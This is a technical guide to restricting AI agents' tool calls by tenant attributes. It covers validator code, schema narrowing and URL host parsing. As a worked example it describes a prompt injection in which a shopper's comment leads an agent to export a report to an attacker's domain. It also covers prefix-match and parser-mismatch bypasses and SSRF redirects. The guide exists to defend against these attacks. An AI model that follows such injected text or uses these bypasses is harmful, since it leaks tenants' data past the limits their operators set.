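# Restricting an AI agent's tool calls by tenant and user attributes

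## Tool calls, tenants and why one rule does not fit every caller

An AI agent is a language model that acts by choosing and calling tools, which are functions a developer has written to query a database, send a message or move a file. Many companies run one agent for all their customers, and each customer organisation is called a tenant. The tenants share the program and its tools, and often the database, but their permissions differ. For example, a bank may forbid its data from leaving the European Union, while a retailer on the same service has no such rule.

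Access control determines who may do what in a computer system. In a service with many tenants, a list of the functions each user may call is rarely enough, because the same function may be allowed for one customer and forbidden for another, depending on the values passed to it. Agents add a further difficulty because a language model writes those values, and outsiders can influence what it writes.

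### One tool and three tenants

For example, suppose a reporting service has an agent with one tool, `export_report(report_id, region, destination_url)`. The tool copies a report into a cloud region (a group of data centres, such as `eu-west-1` in Ireland) and delivers it to a web address. Three tenants use the service, and the operator can keep a policy record of each tenant's limits.

| Tenant | Policy record | Regions | Domains |
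|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | present | `eu-west-1`, `eu-central-1` | `alder.example` |
| Birch | present, marked "unrestricted" | any | any |
| Cobalt | none | unknown | unknown |

Alder's two lists are allowlists, meaning that only the values on them are permitted. An Alder export to `us-east-1` breaks the rule even if the web address is Alder's own, and an export to `eu-west-1` breaks it if the address belongs to somebody else. Birch may send any report anywhere, and its record shows that somebody decided this. Cobalt has no record, and nobody can tell why from the missing row alone. Cobalt may have signed up this morning, a database migration may have dropped its row, or the operator may have assumed that no record meant no limits.

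### What happens in a tool call

Suppose a user at Alder types "send the September sales report to our Frankfurt storage". The application, the program around the model, passes this message to the model along with each tool's definition, which consists of a name, a description and a schema listing the arguments and their types. The model replies with a structured request containing the tool name, `export_report`, and three arguments that the model has written: `r-2209`, `eu-central-1` and `https://alder.example/inbox`. The application extracts the arguments, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then either requests another tool or answers the user.

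Anthropic's *How tool use works*, which documents the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives only the tool's schema and results, not its code. The application can therefore check a call before running it. If it refuses the call, it returns an error instead of a result, and the model can report the refusal or try other values.

Anthropic runs web search and web fetch on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished by the time the application learns of them, so application code cannot stop them in advance. The vast majority of tool calls, however, are to tools like `export_report`, which the developer writes and the application runs.

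### Arguments and context

A tool can also receive input that the model never writes. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for its Agent Development Kit, distinguishes the arguments, which the model sets, from the "Tool Context", which the developer can set deterministically. In its example of a database tool, the model writes the query, and the developer puts a policy into the session that names two tables the agent may read. The tool works out which tables the query would touch and returns an error if any is not on the list.

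Other frameworks make the same split. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer passes in an object holding, for example, the user's name and ID, and OpenAI's *Context management* specifies that this object is "not sent to the LLM". LangChain, a framework for building agents, adds a runtime parameter when the tool runs and leaves it out of the schema that the model receives. Tool code can write to OpenAI's object, whereas LangChain describes its per-run context as immutable. This difference matters for security because hiding a value from the model does not by itself stop other code from changing it.

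For Alder, the policy context would hold the two regions and the domain. The application looks these up based on the caller, which is the authenticated user or service the agent is acting for, and can do so before the model generates any output.

If a developer passed the limits as a fourth argument, `allowed_regions`, and told the model to fill it in from the customer's contract, the tool would be comparing two values that the model wrote. Any text that changed one could change the other. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that serve several tenants, traces the problem to an assumption in older software that a program's source code fixes which values it sends. An attacker who wants an ordinary program to send other values has to alter the code or steal a credential. A language model instead samples its arguments from a probability distribution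 that depends on all the text in its context window, which usually includes material from outsiders, such as emails, support tickets and suppliers' documents. A limit has to rest on the user's identity, and the values the model produces can't be derived from that identity.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means trying to change what a model does by placing text where the model will read it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may follow that line because it processes both instructions and data as text to continue.

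Alder's version could start in a comment field, where a shopper leaves feedback that ends with a request to send a copy of the full report to `https://collector.example/drop`. The feedback goes into the September sales report. When the agent reads the report to summarise it, the model writes a second `export_report` call with that address. The call is well formed and comes from a legitimate session, and the attacker has not forged anything or stolen a password.

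Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy, a term that predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company stored its billing file. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

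Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, but no way to specify which one to use for a given write. The export service has the same problem. To serve every tenant, it needs permission to write to every region and reach any address. When it acts for Alder, it should use far less, but nothing in the bare tool call enforces that limit.

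Where users have different levels of access, Google recommends letting the agent act with the user's own credentials, since the storage system will then refuse anything the user could not have done personally. This solves only part of the problem. The usual way to delegate access is OAuth, a standard under which a user grants an application a token with fixed permissions, and Google notes that those permissions are often broader than the agent needs. An Alder employee whose token allows writing to storage may be able to write to any region, regardless of what Alder's contract requires.

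Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it, so a program never has to look up a name and then check permission separately. He was rightly sceptical of patches that inspect names, because the compiler could not refuse every file in the system directory when some requests for files there might be legitimate. An allowlist check on `destination_url` also inspects names, but it is sounder than the patches he rejected because it permits only the few destinations Alder has approved and does not depend on guessing which ones are sensitive.

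Language models make the old problem harder. David C calls them "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to any tool the model can call. Baig and colleagues add that testing cannot rule out failures, because a model's choices vary from run to run and a clean series of trials shows only that failures are infrequent. Both conclude that the safeguard has to hold even when the model has been fooled. Such a check does not detect injections, though. Alder's domain list would block the attack in the shopper's comment, but the same comment would succeed in one of Birch's reports because Birch allows every destination.

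### Roles, attributes and the rule for Alder

Role-based access control, the most familiar way to assign permissions, grants them by job. An administrator defines roles such as analyst or manager, attaches privileges to each and assigns people to them. Here it can determine whether a given Alder employee may export reports at all. Agent frameworks support this directly. In LangChain, for example, a developer can filter the list of tools by the user's permissions before passing it to the model, so a contractor's agent would have no `export_report` to call.

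Once the tool is on the list, however, the list doesn't restrict where the report goes. A developer could build the destination into the role, with one role for exporters limited to Alder's regions and domain and another for exporters with no limits. But if every tenant has its own domain, 500 tenants need 500 exporter roles, and one more distinction, such as contractors who may use only one region, could double that number. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US standards agency NIST, describes this problem, which is usually called "role explosion".

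Their alternative, attribute-based access control, decides each request by evaluating a policy against attributes of the person asking, attributes of the thing requested and, where relevant, conditions such as the time of day. A role becomes one attribute among several. For an Alder analyst, the others include the tenant, the permitted regions and the permitted domains. The guide predates tool-calling agents and has no category for tool arguments, but `region` and `destination_url` fit well enough as attributes of the destination. One rule then serves every tenant that has a record:

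```
permit the export if
    unrestricted(caller)
    or ( region is in regions(caller)
         and host(destination_url) is in domains(caller) )
```

Here `host` extracts the domain name from a web address. The restriction "EU regions for Alder only" follows from the rule combined with Alder's record, and is not written in the rule itself. If Alder later approves a third region, the operator edits only the record.

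The rule gives no answer for Cobalt because `regions(caller)` has no value. When information a check needs is missing, the check fails closed if it refuses the call and fails open if it permits it. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, classes failing open as falling back to a less secure state. Cobalt's export goes through only if the developer built the check to fail open.

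### Where to put the rule

A developer has broadly three places for Alder's limits: the system prompt, the tool's schema and a check outside the model.

The system prompt is the text that a developer puts in front of every conversation. The application can fill it in for each caller, so it can include a sentence such as "export only to eu-west-1 or eu-central-1, and only to alder.example". A model that has these limits in its prompt will usually propose a permitted call the first time, which avoids a refusal and a retry. But the prompt fails as a security boundary, because it shares the context window with the shopper's comment and the model has no reliable way to rank one above the other. For this reason, AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* rates authorisation that exists only in prompt instructions as insufficient.

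A schema is firmer. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes an option in which the provider restricts the model's output during generation, so that the arguments always match the declared types and, where the developer has listed the possible values, always come from that list. With the regions listed, the model could not invent one that does not exist. But a developer normally writes one schema for all tenants. The list has to include `us-east-1` because Birch may use it, so the schema allows it for Alder too.

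The application could generate a separate schema for each caller, with only two regions in Alder's, and this is sensible as a first filter. To do so, however, it would have to read Alder's policy record, which would already give it everything a proper check needs. Web addresses are also harder to list than regions, since a single domain can have any number of them. And the schema restricts only the calls that the model generates under it. Baig and colleagues assume an attacker who can also send requests straight to the server that runs the tools, without going through the model.

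That leaves a check outside the model, which runs after the model writes the call and before the tool acts on it. It takes the arguments from the call and the limits from the policy context, and the same inputs always produce the same answer, whatever the conversation contained. AWS recommends this kind of deterministic check and describes rules that combine the tool's input with the user's role and tenant-level identifiers from the login token. In one example, clinicians can reschedule appointments only for patients in their own panel. Like Alder's rule, this one narrows a general permission using data about the caller.

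If the records behind such a check are wrong, the check will still enforce them. Google also cautions that checking parameters in advance may not work for every tool, because the information a rule needs is not always visible in them. In `export_report`, the region is visible and the domain can be extracted with a little work. The report ID, `r-2209`, doesn't show which tenant owns the report or what the report contains, so a check that depends on either has to look it up.

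## How a validator reads the caller's limits and checks the arguments

The rule for Alder compares two arguments of one tool with two lists. To state it for any tool, let *c* be the caller's policy context, *t* the tool and *i* one of the tool's arguments. P(c, t, i) is the set of values that this caller may use for that argument. R(t) is the set of arguments that the operator has chosen to restrict, and x_i is the value that the model wrote for argument *i*. The call runs only if

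```
x_i ∈ P(c, t, i)    for every i in R(t)
```

For `export_report`, R(t) contains `region` and `destination_url`. Alder's set for `region` consists of `eu-west-1` and `eu-central-1`. Its set for `destination_url` contains every web address on `alder.example`, so the code stores the domain and tests whether an address belongs to it. For Birch, both sets contain every possible value. For Cobalt, both sets are undefined. This differs from an empty set, which would make the validator refuse every call.

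The rule ignores arguments outside R(t). If a developer later adds a `notify_email` argument and forgets to restrict it, the agent can send notices about Alder's reports to anyone and its calls will still pass. `report_id` has the same gap, because nothing yet checks whether the report belongs to Alder.

The rule also tests each argument separately. Suppose Alder opens a second domain, `archive.alder.example`, and its contract allows that domain only with `eu-central-1`. With two regions and two domains, the contract allows three of the four combinations, and separate lists of regions and domains can't describe exactly those three. The developer then needs a set of permitted combinations and a check that receives both arguments.

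### The order of the steps

A complete call for an Alder user goes through six steps:

1. The application authenticates the user and learns that the caller belongs to Alder.
2. The application reads Alder's policy record and builds the policy context from it, before it sends anything to the model.
3. The model writes a call, and the framework checks that the arguments have the right types.
4. The validator compares the arguments with the limits in the policy context.
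5. If the operator requires approval for this tool, a person sees the call and decides.
6. The validator runs again if there was an approval, and the tool executes.

Pydantic AI, Pydantic's agent framework for Python, covers the steps from the third onwards. It checks the arguments against the parameter types in the function's Python definition. If the model leaves out `region`, the framework returns an error to the model without running the validator, so the validator can assume that it has three strings. But according to Pydantic's *Advanced Tool Features*, when a developer builds a tool from a hand-written schema with `Tool.from_schema`, the framework passes the model's arguments to the function without checking their types. A validator for such a tool has to check the types itself.

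The fourth step is a function that the developer attaches to the tool through the `args_validator` parameter. It receives the run context, which holds whatever the application passed in at the start of the run, followed by the same parameters as the tool. Because it receives all the parameters together, it can check the arguments against Alder's three permitted combinations. It can also perform input and output, such as querying a database for the owner of `r-2209`.

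Approval comes after the validator so that the model can correct a bad region without human review, and so that a busy manager never gets the chance to approve an export to an unknown address. *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, documentation from the security vendor Arcjet, describes approval in OpenAI's framework as human confirmation, "not policy".

Some operators want both a hard limit and a person's judgement. In Pydantic's example of a money transfer tool, the validator refuses any amount above a ceiling from the run context and sends other amounts over 100 to a person for approval. With a ceiling of 1,000, a request for 500 waits for approval and a request for 1,500 goes back to the model. Alder could use the same design, with the region and domain lists as the hard limit and the type of report determining whether a person must review the request. Pydantic's *Deferred Tools* advises developers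 to decide when approval is needed using arguments and context that code can check, not the model's self-reported confidence or risk score.

An approval may take hours. Pydantic AI can end the run while it waits and continue in a new one. When the approved call resumes, the framework validates the arguments again, including any edits the approver made. An Alder manager therefore cannot approve a call into `us-east-1`, even by typing in the region. The application has to supply the policy context again for the new run, and it should reread Alder's record in case the limits changed during the wait.

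The approver should also see the values that the tool will receive. These can differ from what the model sent, because validation fills in defaults and a developer's hooks (functions that the framework runs at set points) can rewrite values. Pydantic AI keeps the two versions separately and recommends showing the validated one. Its `before_tool_execute` hook runs after the approval, and Pydantic suggests it for changes that should happen only then. It is a poor place to change `region` or `destination_url`, because the validator has already finished.

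### A validator for the export tool

In Pydantic AI, the object that the application passes into a run goes by the name `deps`. Here it carries the policy context:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass
from pydantic_ai import Agent, ModelRetry, RunContext, ToolFailed

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class PolicyContext:
    unrestricted: bool
    regions: frozenset[str]
    domains: frozenset[str]

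def check_export(ctx: RunContext[PolicyContext], report_id: str,
                 region: str, destination_url: str) -> None:
    policy = ctx.deps
    if policy.unrestricted:
        return
    if host(destination_url) not in policy.domains:
        raise ToolFailed("This destination is not approved.")
    if region not in policy.regions:
        allowed = ", ".join(sorted(policy.regions))
        raise ModelRetry(f"Region not permitted. Use one of: {allowed}.")

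agent = Agent(MODEL, deps_type=PolicyContext)

@agent.tool(args_validator=check_export)
def export_report(ctx: RunContext[PolicyContext], report_id: str,
                  region: str, destination_url: str) -> str:
    ...

agent.run_sync(message, deps=load_policy(user))
```

`load_policy` reads the tenant's record. `host` is the function from the rule for Alder, and it is harder to write safely than it looks. The `frozen` setting makes Python raise an error if tool code tries to assign a new value to a field.

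Suppose an Alder user asks for the September report "in our storage" and doesn't name a region. The model guesses a region and writes the arguments `r-2209`, `us-east-1` and `https://alder.example/inbox`. All three are strings, so the type check passes. Alder has restrictions, so the validator checks the address and then the region. `alder.example` is in the set of permitted domains, but `us-east-1` is not in the set of permitted regions. The validator raises `ModelRetry`, the export function does not run, and the model receives the message "Region not permitted. Use one of: eu-central-1, eu-west-1." The model then repeats the call with `eu-west-1`. The domain and region are now both permitted, so the validator returns without raising anything and the function copies the report.

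The call that the shopper's comment triggered, with `https://collector.example/drop` as the address, fails the domain test whatever region it names. I put the domain test before the region test because otherwise a call that was wrong on both counts would use up a retry fixing the region and then fail anyway.

A validator permits a call by returning `None`, which is also what a Python function returns when it reaches its end without a `return` statement. A forgotten branch therefore permits the call, so the tests for a validator should include a forbidden value for every restricted argument. If the application starts a run without passing the policy context as `deps`, however, `ctx.deps` is `None`, so reading `policy.unrestricted` raises an ordinary Python error and the run ends before the export.

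### The same check in other frameworks

In Google's Agent Development Kit, a developer can put the check inside the tool function, as in the database tool described earlier, or in front of it. A check inside the function runs whenever any code calls the function. Pydantic AI's validator runs only when Pydantic AI handles the call, so a nightly job that imports `export_report` and calls it directly skips `check_export`.

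When the developer can't change the tool, Google recommends a before-tool callback, a function that receives the tool, its arguments and the context before each call. If it returns a dictionary, the framework skips the tool and gives the dictionary to the model as the result. If it returns `None`, the call goes ahead, so a forgotten branch can let a call through here too. Google's example blocks the call if the user ID in the arguments differs from the one in the session, so P, in the notation above, has exactly one member. For rules that several agents share, Google prefers plugins. A developer configures a plugin once on the runner, the component that executes agents, and it applies to every agent that uses that runner.

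Many published samples use the older types `ToolContext` and `CallbackContext`. Google's *Agent context* explains that in Python and TypeScript a single type, `Context`, has replaced both, and that new code should use it. Like OpenAI's context object, `Context` lets tool code change its contents, including a policy in the session state.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, each tool has a list of input guardrails, which are functions that run before the tool does. A guardrail that finds `us-east-1` in an Alder call can reject it with a message by calling `reject_content`. The tool does not run, and the agent continues with the message. A guardrail can also stop the whole run by raising an exception. Arcjet warns against raising one for an ordinary refusal, because the exception either halts the run or is lost in the SDK's default error handling.

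Guardrails on the user's message can't replace the validator, because that message doesn't contain the arguments the model will write later. OpenAI also lets these guardrails run in parallel with the agent to save time, so the agent may already be working when one is triggered.

A LangChain developer can check the arguments against the caller's limits at the top of the tool function, reading the limits from the runtime parameter, as in Google's database tool. LangChain also supports middleware around tool calls, which can return an error message without calling the tool.

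### Validation context, and a pattern that skips the check

Pydantic's validation library has its own way to pass in outside information, which is older than `args_validator`. A developer can attach a validator to a single field, and the code that starts validation can supply a context object, which the validator reads as `info.context`. Pydantic AI supports this for tool arguments through the `validation_context` setting. A developer could define a `Region` type with its own check and use it in twenty tools, and each tool would apply Alder's limits without a separate validator.

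The difficulty is that the context is optional. It defaults to `None` in both Pydantic and Pydantic AI, and whoever writes the validator decides what happens without it. *How to Minimize LLM Hallucinations with Pydantic Validators* (Liu, 2024) shows a pattern that many developers have probably copied. Its validator removes a list of unwanted words from a text, but the code that does this is inside an `if context:` block, so, as Liu notes, the validator does nothing without context.

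For cleaning up text that is reasonable, since a missing word list should not stop the program. For a permission it is a serious mistake. A region check in this style would look like this:

```python
def region_allowed(value: str, info: ValidationInfo) -> str:
    if info.context:
        if value not in info.context["regions"]:
            raise ValueError("region not permitted")
    return value
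```

If a developer forgets the setting on an agent that has one of the twenty tools, this check accepts `us-east-1` for Alder, and the rest of the system looks normal. An empty dictionary has the same effect because Python treats it as false. Tests that always supply a context will not find the fault.

The repair is to treat a missing context as an error:

```python
def region_allowed(value: str, info: ValidationInfo) -> str:
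    if info.context is None:
        raise RuntimeError("no policy context supplied")
    if value not in info.context["regions"]:
        raise ValueError("region not permitted")
    return value
```

Pydantic converts a `ValueError` into a validation error, which Pydantic AI returns to the model so that it can correct the call. A `RuntimeError` passes through and ends the run. The validator raises a `RuntimeError` when the context is missing because the model can't fix that by choosing another region, and the operator needs to know about it.

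A field validator also receives one value at a time by default, so Alder's three permitted combinations are harder to express there than in a function that receives all the arguments. For permission rules, `args_validator` is the better choice in Pydantic AI, mainly because the framework always passes it the run context.

### What the model receives after a refusal

The frameworks differ in what a refusal does to the rest of the run.

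| How the code refuses | What the model receives | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI, `ModelRetry` | the message, as a request to correct the call | continues until the retry limit, then ends with an error |
| Pydantic AI, `ToolFailed` | the message, as a final failure | continues, with no effect on the retry count |
| Google ADK, callback returns a dictionary | the dictionary, in place of the tool's result | continues |
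| OpenAI Agents SDK, `reject_content` | the message | continues |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, exception from a guardrail | nothing | ends |

Pydantic suggests `ModelRetry` when the model should try again with corrections, and `ToolFailed` when the call is finished and the result is a failure. A policy refusal can fit either case. If the model guessed `us-east-1`, a retry gives the user what they wanted. But if the user asked for the US region by name, a retry message that lists two European regions may lead the model to pick one and store the report in Ireland without telling the user. The validator cannot distinguish these cases because it receives the arguments but not the reasons for them. One remedy is to add a sentence to the retry message asking the model to tell the user if they requested the refused region. The model may ignore this instruction, but that isn't dangerous because the validator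 also checks the next call.

I would always use `ToolFailed` for the address, because an agent should never choose a different recipient for a report on its own, and an unapproved address is more likely to be a sign of an injection.

#### Retry limits

By default, Pydantic AI allows each tool one retry and ends the run with an error if the second attempt also fails. A developer who wants the first refusal to be final can set the limit to zero. Retry limits help control cost but are weak against someone testing which calls are allowed. Pydantic's *Retries* explains that each tool has its own counter, which resets when the tool succeeds. If injected text led the model to alternate permitted and forbidden exports, the run could continue for a long time without the one-retry limit ending it.

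`ToolFailed` does not change that counter. A limit on the number of tool calls won't stop a loop of failures either, because it counts only successful calls. The cap on model requests per run does stop the loop, and it is 50 unless the developer changes it. Repeated attempts matter mainly when the validator has a flaw that some unusual value would expose, such as a mistake in how it reads web addresses, because an exact validator applies the same test every time.

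#### Naming the allowed values

Google's database example returns the full list of permitted tables in its error message, which helps the model correct itself in one step and lets it give the user a proper explanation. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* instead recommends error messages that give the category of failure but leave out internal details, which someone could use for further probing.

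How much a refusal message should disclose depends on the list. Alder's regions are in its own contract, so an Alder employee gains nothing by learning them. A list of approved domains can be more sensitive. If it includes a law firm that specialises in mergers, any employee who can trigger a refusal can find that out. The list also gives a model compromised by a prompt injection a choice of destinations that will work, which could help an attacker if one of them is a file-sharing service where anyone can open an account. The validator above therefore names the regions but not the domains. Neither message should mention what other tenants may do.

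The error messages also leave out the refused value. The address in a refused call may have come from the shopper's comment, and repeating it would put the attacker's text into a message from the application. Pydantic notes the same problem with checks on a model's final answer, because their error messages often quote the rejected text. Pydantic AI wraps that feedback in tags to mark it off.

Details that the model should not see can go into a log. For each retried call, Pydantic AI records the reason for the retry and how many retries the tool has used, and it sends neither to the model. This record leaves out the refusal that exhausts the retry limit, which appears only as the exception that ends the run, so a log has to capture both the record and the exception. AWS recommends an alarm on the rate of failed validations, since a rise can mean an injection attempt or a misconfiguration.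 If a burst of calls is refused because of their regions an hour after somebody edited Alder's record, the edit was probably wrong.

Refusals also stay in the message history, so the model sees them again if the application reuses that history in a later run. If Alder's contract has since changed to allow `us-east-1`, the model may tell the user that the region is unavailable without trying it. Pydantic AI lets the developer filter these messages out of the history.

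### Narrowing the schema

The model would not have guessed `us-east-1` if it had known Alder's regions from the start. Pydantic AI supports this through a `prepare` function, which runs at each step of a run and can change the tool's definition before the model receives it, or remove the tool for that step by returning `None`. This one writes the caller's regions into the schema:

```python
from copy import deepcopy
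from dataclasses import replace

async def narrow_regions(ctx, tool_def):
    if ctx.deps.unrestricted:
        return tool_def
    if not ctx.deps.regions:
        return None
    schema = deepcopy(tool_def.parameters_json_schema)
    schema["properties"]["region"]["enum"] = sorted(ctx.deps.regions)
    return replace(tool_def, parameters_json_schema=schema)
```

Alder's model now gets a `region` argument with two possible values, and Birch's gets one that accepts any string. A tenant with no permitted regions doesn't get the tool.

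`replace` copies the definition but not the schema dictionary inside it. Without `deepcopy`, a framework that reuses that dictionary between runs could show Alder's regions to another tenant. Sorting keeps the schema identical between requests, which saves money because providers cache the unchanged beginning of a request, and tool definitions usually come first. Python does not guarantee the order of a set, so an unsorted list could differ between two servers and make the cache useless. Even with sorting, tenants with different lists can't share the cache from the tool definitions onwards, which is a significant expense for a service with long prompts and hundreds of small customers.

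This narrowing is useful, but it does not enforce anything. Pydantic AI checks the model's arguments against the function's signature, where `region` is still a plain string. If the model passes `us-east-1` despite the shorter list, the type check succeeds, and only `check_export` can stop the call before the tool runs.

Whether the model can write such a value depends on the provider. Strict mode would prevent it, but Pydantic describes its `strict` flag as a request. Pydantic AI translates the flag for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock, and other providers ignore it. It is off by default for Anthropic, Bedrock and Mistral. If a schema doesn't fit a provider's rules for strict mode, the provider may receive an altered version or the tool may lose the setting. AWS recommends strict mode with lists of permitted values, saying this removes much of the work from later checks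 but doesn't replace validation in the application.

Hiding a whole tool is somewhat stronger than hiding a value. If the model calls a tool that is not available at that step, Pydantic AI rejects the call before any tool runs. This covers only calls that arrive through the framework, so the nightly job from earlier could still call the function.

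## Matching domains, regions and free text against a list

The domain limit in `check_export` depends on a function, `host`, that hasn't been written yet. Region codes are easy to compare, but they don't determine where a report ends up. SQL queries are even harder to check because the code must first identify what a query would read.

### From a web address to a host

In the web address (URL) `https://alder.example:443/inbox`, the scheme is `https`, the host is `alder.example`, the port is `443` (a number that selects one service on a server) and the path is `/inbox`. A username and password, called the userinfo, can come before the host, followed by an `@` sign. text/plain's *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* (2026), a guide by an employee who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, gives the example `https://victim.com:80@random.text.evil.com/`. Its host is `random.text.evil.com`,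 though many people would think it was `victim.com`. If `victim.com` is on the approved list, code that looks for an approved name anywhere in the string will accept this URL.

The check therefore has to parse the address to extract the host, then normalise the host, because one host can have several spellings. The parser in WHATWG's *URL*, the standard for web browsers, turns `EXAMPLE.COM` into `example.com`. It converts names with letters outside ASCII, the basic English character set, to an ASCII form that starts with `xn--`, so `faß.example` becomes `xn--fa-hia.example`. The numerical addresses `127.0.0.2`, `127.2` and `2130706434` all refer to the same machine. These variants are a serious problem for a blocklist, a list of forbidden values, which has to recognise every one of them. Numerical addresses can't get past an allowlist of names, because they don't match any listed name, such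 as `alder.example`.

This version of `host` uses httpx, a Python library for sending web requests:

```python
import httpx

def host(url: str) -> str | None:
    if not url.isascii() or "\\" in url:
        return None
    try:
        parsed = httpx.URL(url)
    except httpx.InvalidURL:
        return None
    if parsed.scheme != "https" or parsed.userinfo or parsed.port is not None:
        return None
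    return parsed.raw_host.decode("ascii")
```

httpx puts the host in lower case and gives the port as `None` when it is the normal one for the scheme. For anything out of the ordinary, the function itself returns `None`, which is on no tenant's list, so the validator refuses the call. A few harmless addresses fail as well, such as one with an unescaped accent in its path. That seems a small price for a tool that sends reports out of the building.

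The table tests four addresses against Alder's single domain. The first two belong to Alder and the last two to somebody else.

| Address | Address starts with `https://alder.example` | Host ends with `alder.example` | Host equals `alder.example` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://alder.example/inbox` | permits | permits | permits |
| `https://ALDER.example:443/inbox` | refuses | permits | permits |
| `https://alder.example.collector.example/drop` | permits | refuses | refuses |
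| `https://notalder.example/inbox` | refuses | permits | refuses |

Only the last column is right in every row. The third address is dangerous because whoever owns `collector.example` controls every name that ends in `.collector.example`, whatever comes before it. The fourth is a different name that ends in the same letters.

### Prefix comparisons in released software

Two advisories from February 2026 describe the error in the table's first column of results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can fetch from a list of trusted documentation sites without asking the user. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that the code checked addresses against this list with `startsWith()`. An attacker could have registered a longer domain that began with a trusted name, and Claude Code could then have sent requests there, possibly carrying data,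 without the user's consent. The advisory rates the flaw as high severity, and version 1.0.111 fixed it.

The other case is a web crawler in LangChain's community package for JavaScript. By default the crawler stays on the site where it starts, a rule it also used to enforce with `startsWith()`. GCVE's *GHSA-GF3V-FWQG-4VH7* (2026) reports that anyone who could place a link on a crawled page could send the crawler to another site. The developers replaced the string test with an origin check, which parses both addresses and requires the same scheme, host and port. NVD's *CVE-2026-26019 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists 1.1.14 as the first safe version.

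Both checks were on by default, and both would have passed an ordinary test, because a prefix comparison correctly rejects an unrelated domain such as `collector.example`. Tests for a domain check need near misses like those in the last two rows of the table.

### Subdomains, ports and look-alike names

Some tenants will want one entry to cover all their subdomains. Browsers face a similar question when they decide which sites may receive a cookie. IETF's *I-D Action*, a mailing-list message about revising the cookie standard, quotes the existing rule: the host must equal the domain, or else end with it and have a dot immediately before it. In Python that is one line:

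```python
covered = name == domain or name.endswith("." + domain)
```

The dot makes the comparison match only whole labels, the parts of a domain name between dots, so `reports.alder.example` passes and `notalder.example` does not.

For outgoing reports, exact hosts are still the better default. In the earlier variation, Alder's contract allowed `archive.alder.example` only with `eu-central-1`. If the entry `alder.example` covered subdomains, it would allow the archive in either region, and the contract's restriction would have no effect. Companies also often point subdomains at outside suppliers, such as a help desk provider, which could then receive the reports.

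Allowing a domain with all its subdomains is riskier on shared hosting. GitHub gives subdomains of `github.io` to its users, so an entry for `github.io` with subdomains would permit all of them. The Public Suffix List catalogues such domains. WHATWG advises against relying on it as a hard security boundary, because different programs carry different copies. Software can still use it to warn an administrator who is about to add an entry like this.

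Security products often match loosely on purpose. In Microsoft's SmartScreen, a rule that blocks `https://x.com` also blocks `http://x.com:12345`, and the text/plain blog explains that a different party very rarely controls another port on the same host. Loose matching makes sense for a blocklist, where an extra match causes some inconvenience. On an allowlist, every extra match is another place data can go, so `host` accepts only `https` on its default port.

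An older version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warned that a Cyrillic "а" can make a false `amazon.com` look identical to the real one, and advised ASCII-only entries. An exact comparison won't match the two names, because their ASCII forms differ, so the code needs little special handling. But a person could mistake one for the other when pasting a domain into Alder's record or approving a call, so both screens should show the `xn--` form.

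### Between the check and the connection

A correct check can still fail if the program that makes the connection reads the address differently. This happened in vLLM, an open-source server for running language models, which can load images from addresses that users supply. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) reports that vLLM checked the host with one Python library and fetched the file with another. The two interpreted backslashes differently, so a request could pass the check and go to an internal machine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) reports that the first repair was incomplete because one function still checked addresses with a different parser from the one its web client used. Version 0.17.0 fixed that.

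The fix is to parse the URL with the client's own parser and pass the client the parsed result. `host` uses httpx for this reason, so `export_report` must also send its requests with httpx. If the tool is later switched to another library, the validator and the client can again parse the same URL differently, even though the validator hasn't changed.

A server can also redirect a request to a host that the validator never checked, and many clients follow the redirect automatically. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* warns that attackers use chains of redirects in this way. With redirect codes 307 and 308, the client also resends the body, which in this case is the report. For this class of attack, OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), part of a well-known list of web security risks, recommends putting the scheme, port and destination on an allowlist and turning redirects off. Cornucopia's *Server-Side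 Request Forgery (SSRF)* reprints this advice. httpx doesn't follow redirects by default. A tool that needs them should repeat the whole check at each step and drop credentials when the host changes. Docker's agent fetch tool drops every header the operator has set when a redirect leads to a different host.

Finally, the check compares domain names, but the connection goes to an IP address that the domain name system (DNS) supplies. This matters little for Alder, since an attacker would need control over Alder's own DNS records. But Birch may use any domain, and anybody can point a domain at a private address inside the operator's network. On cloud machines, one such address belongs to the metadata service, which can issue credentials. agwa.name's *Preventing Server Side Request Forgery in Golang* explains that looking up the name first and refusing unsafe results is not enough, because the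 client does its own lookup later and an attacker's DNS server can give a different answer the second time. The code has to test the address that the connection is about to use.

This test belongs in the code that delivers the report, because `check_export` returns early for Birch. "Unrestricted" in Birch's record means that Birch can choose any recipient except the operator's own machines. LangChain's repair similarly blocks metadata addresses regardless of settings.

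### How web search tools match domains

With a provider's own web tools, the comparison happens in code that the operator can't see or change. The domain list on the tool is therefore the main control over which sites it uses. Anthropic's *Server tools*, Anthropic's *Web search tool* and OpenAI's *Web search* document these rules:

| | Claude | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme in an entry | leave out | leave out |
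| Subdomains of an entry | included | included |
| Paths, such as `example.com/blog` | web search only | not mentioned |
| Wildcards | only in the path | not mentioned |
| Allowed and blocked lists together | the API returns an error | the text presents them as alternatives, but an example sets both |
| Length of a list | no stated number, though a very long list can cause an error | 100 domains |

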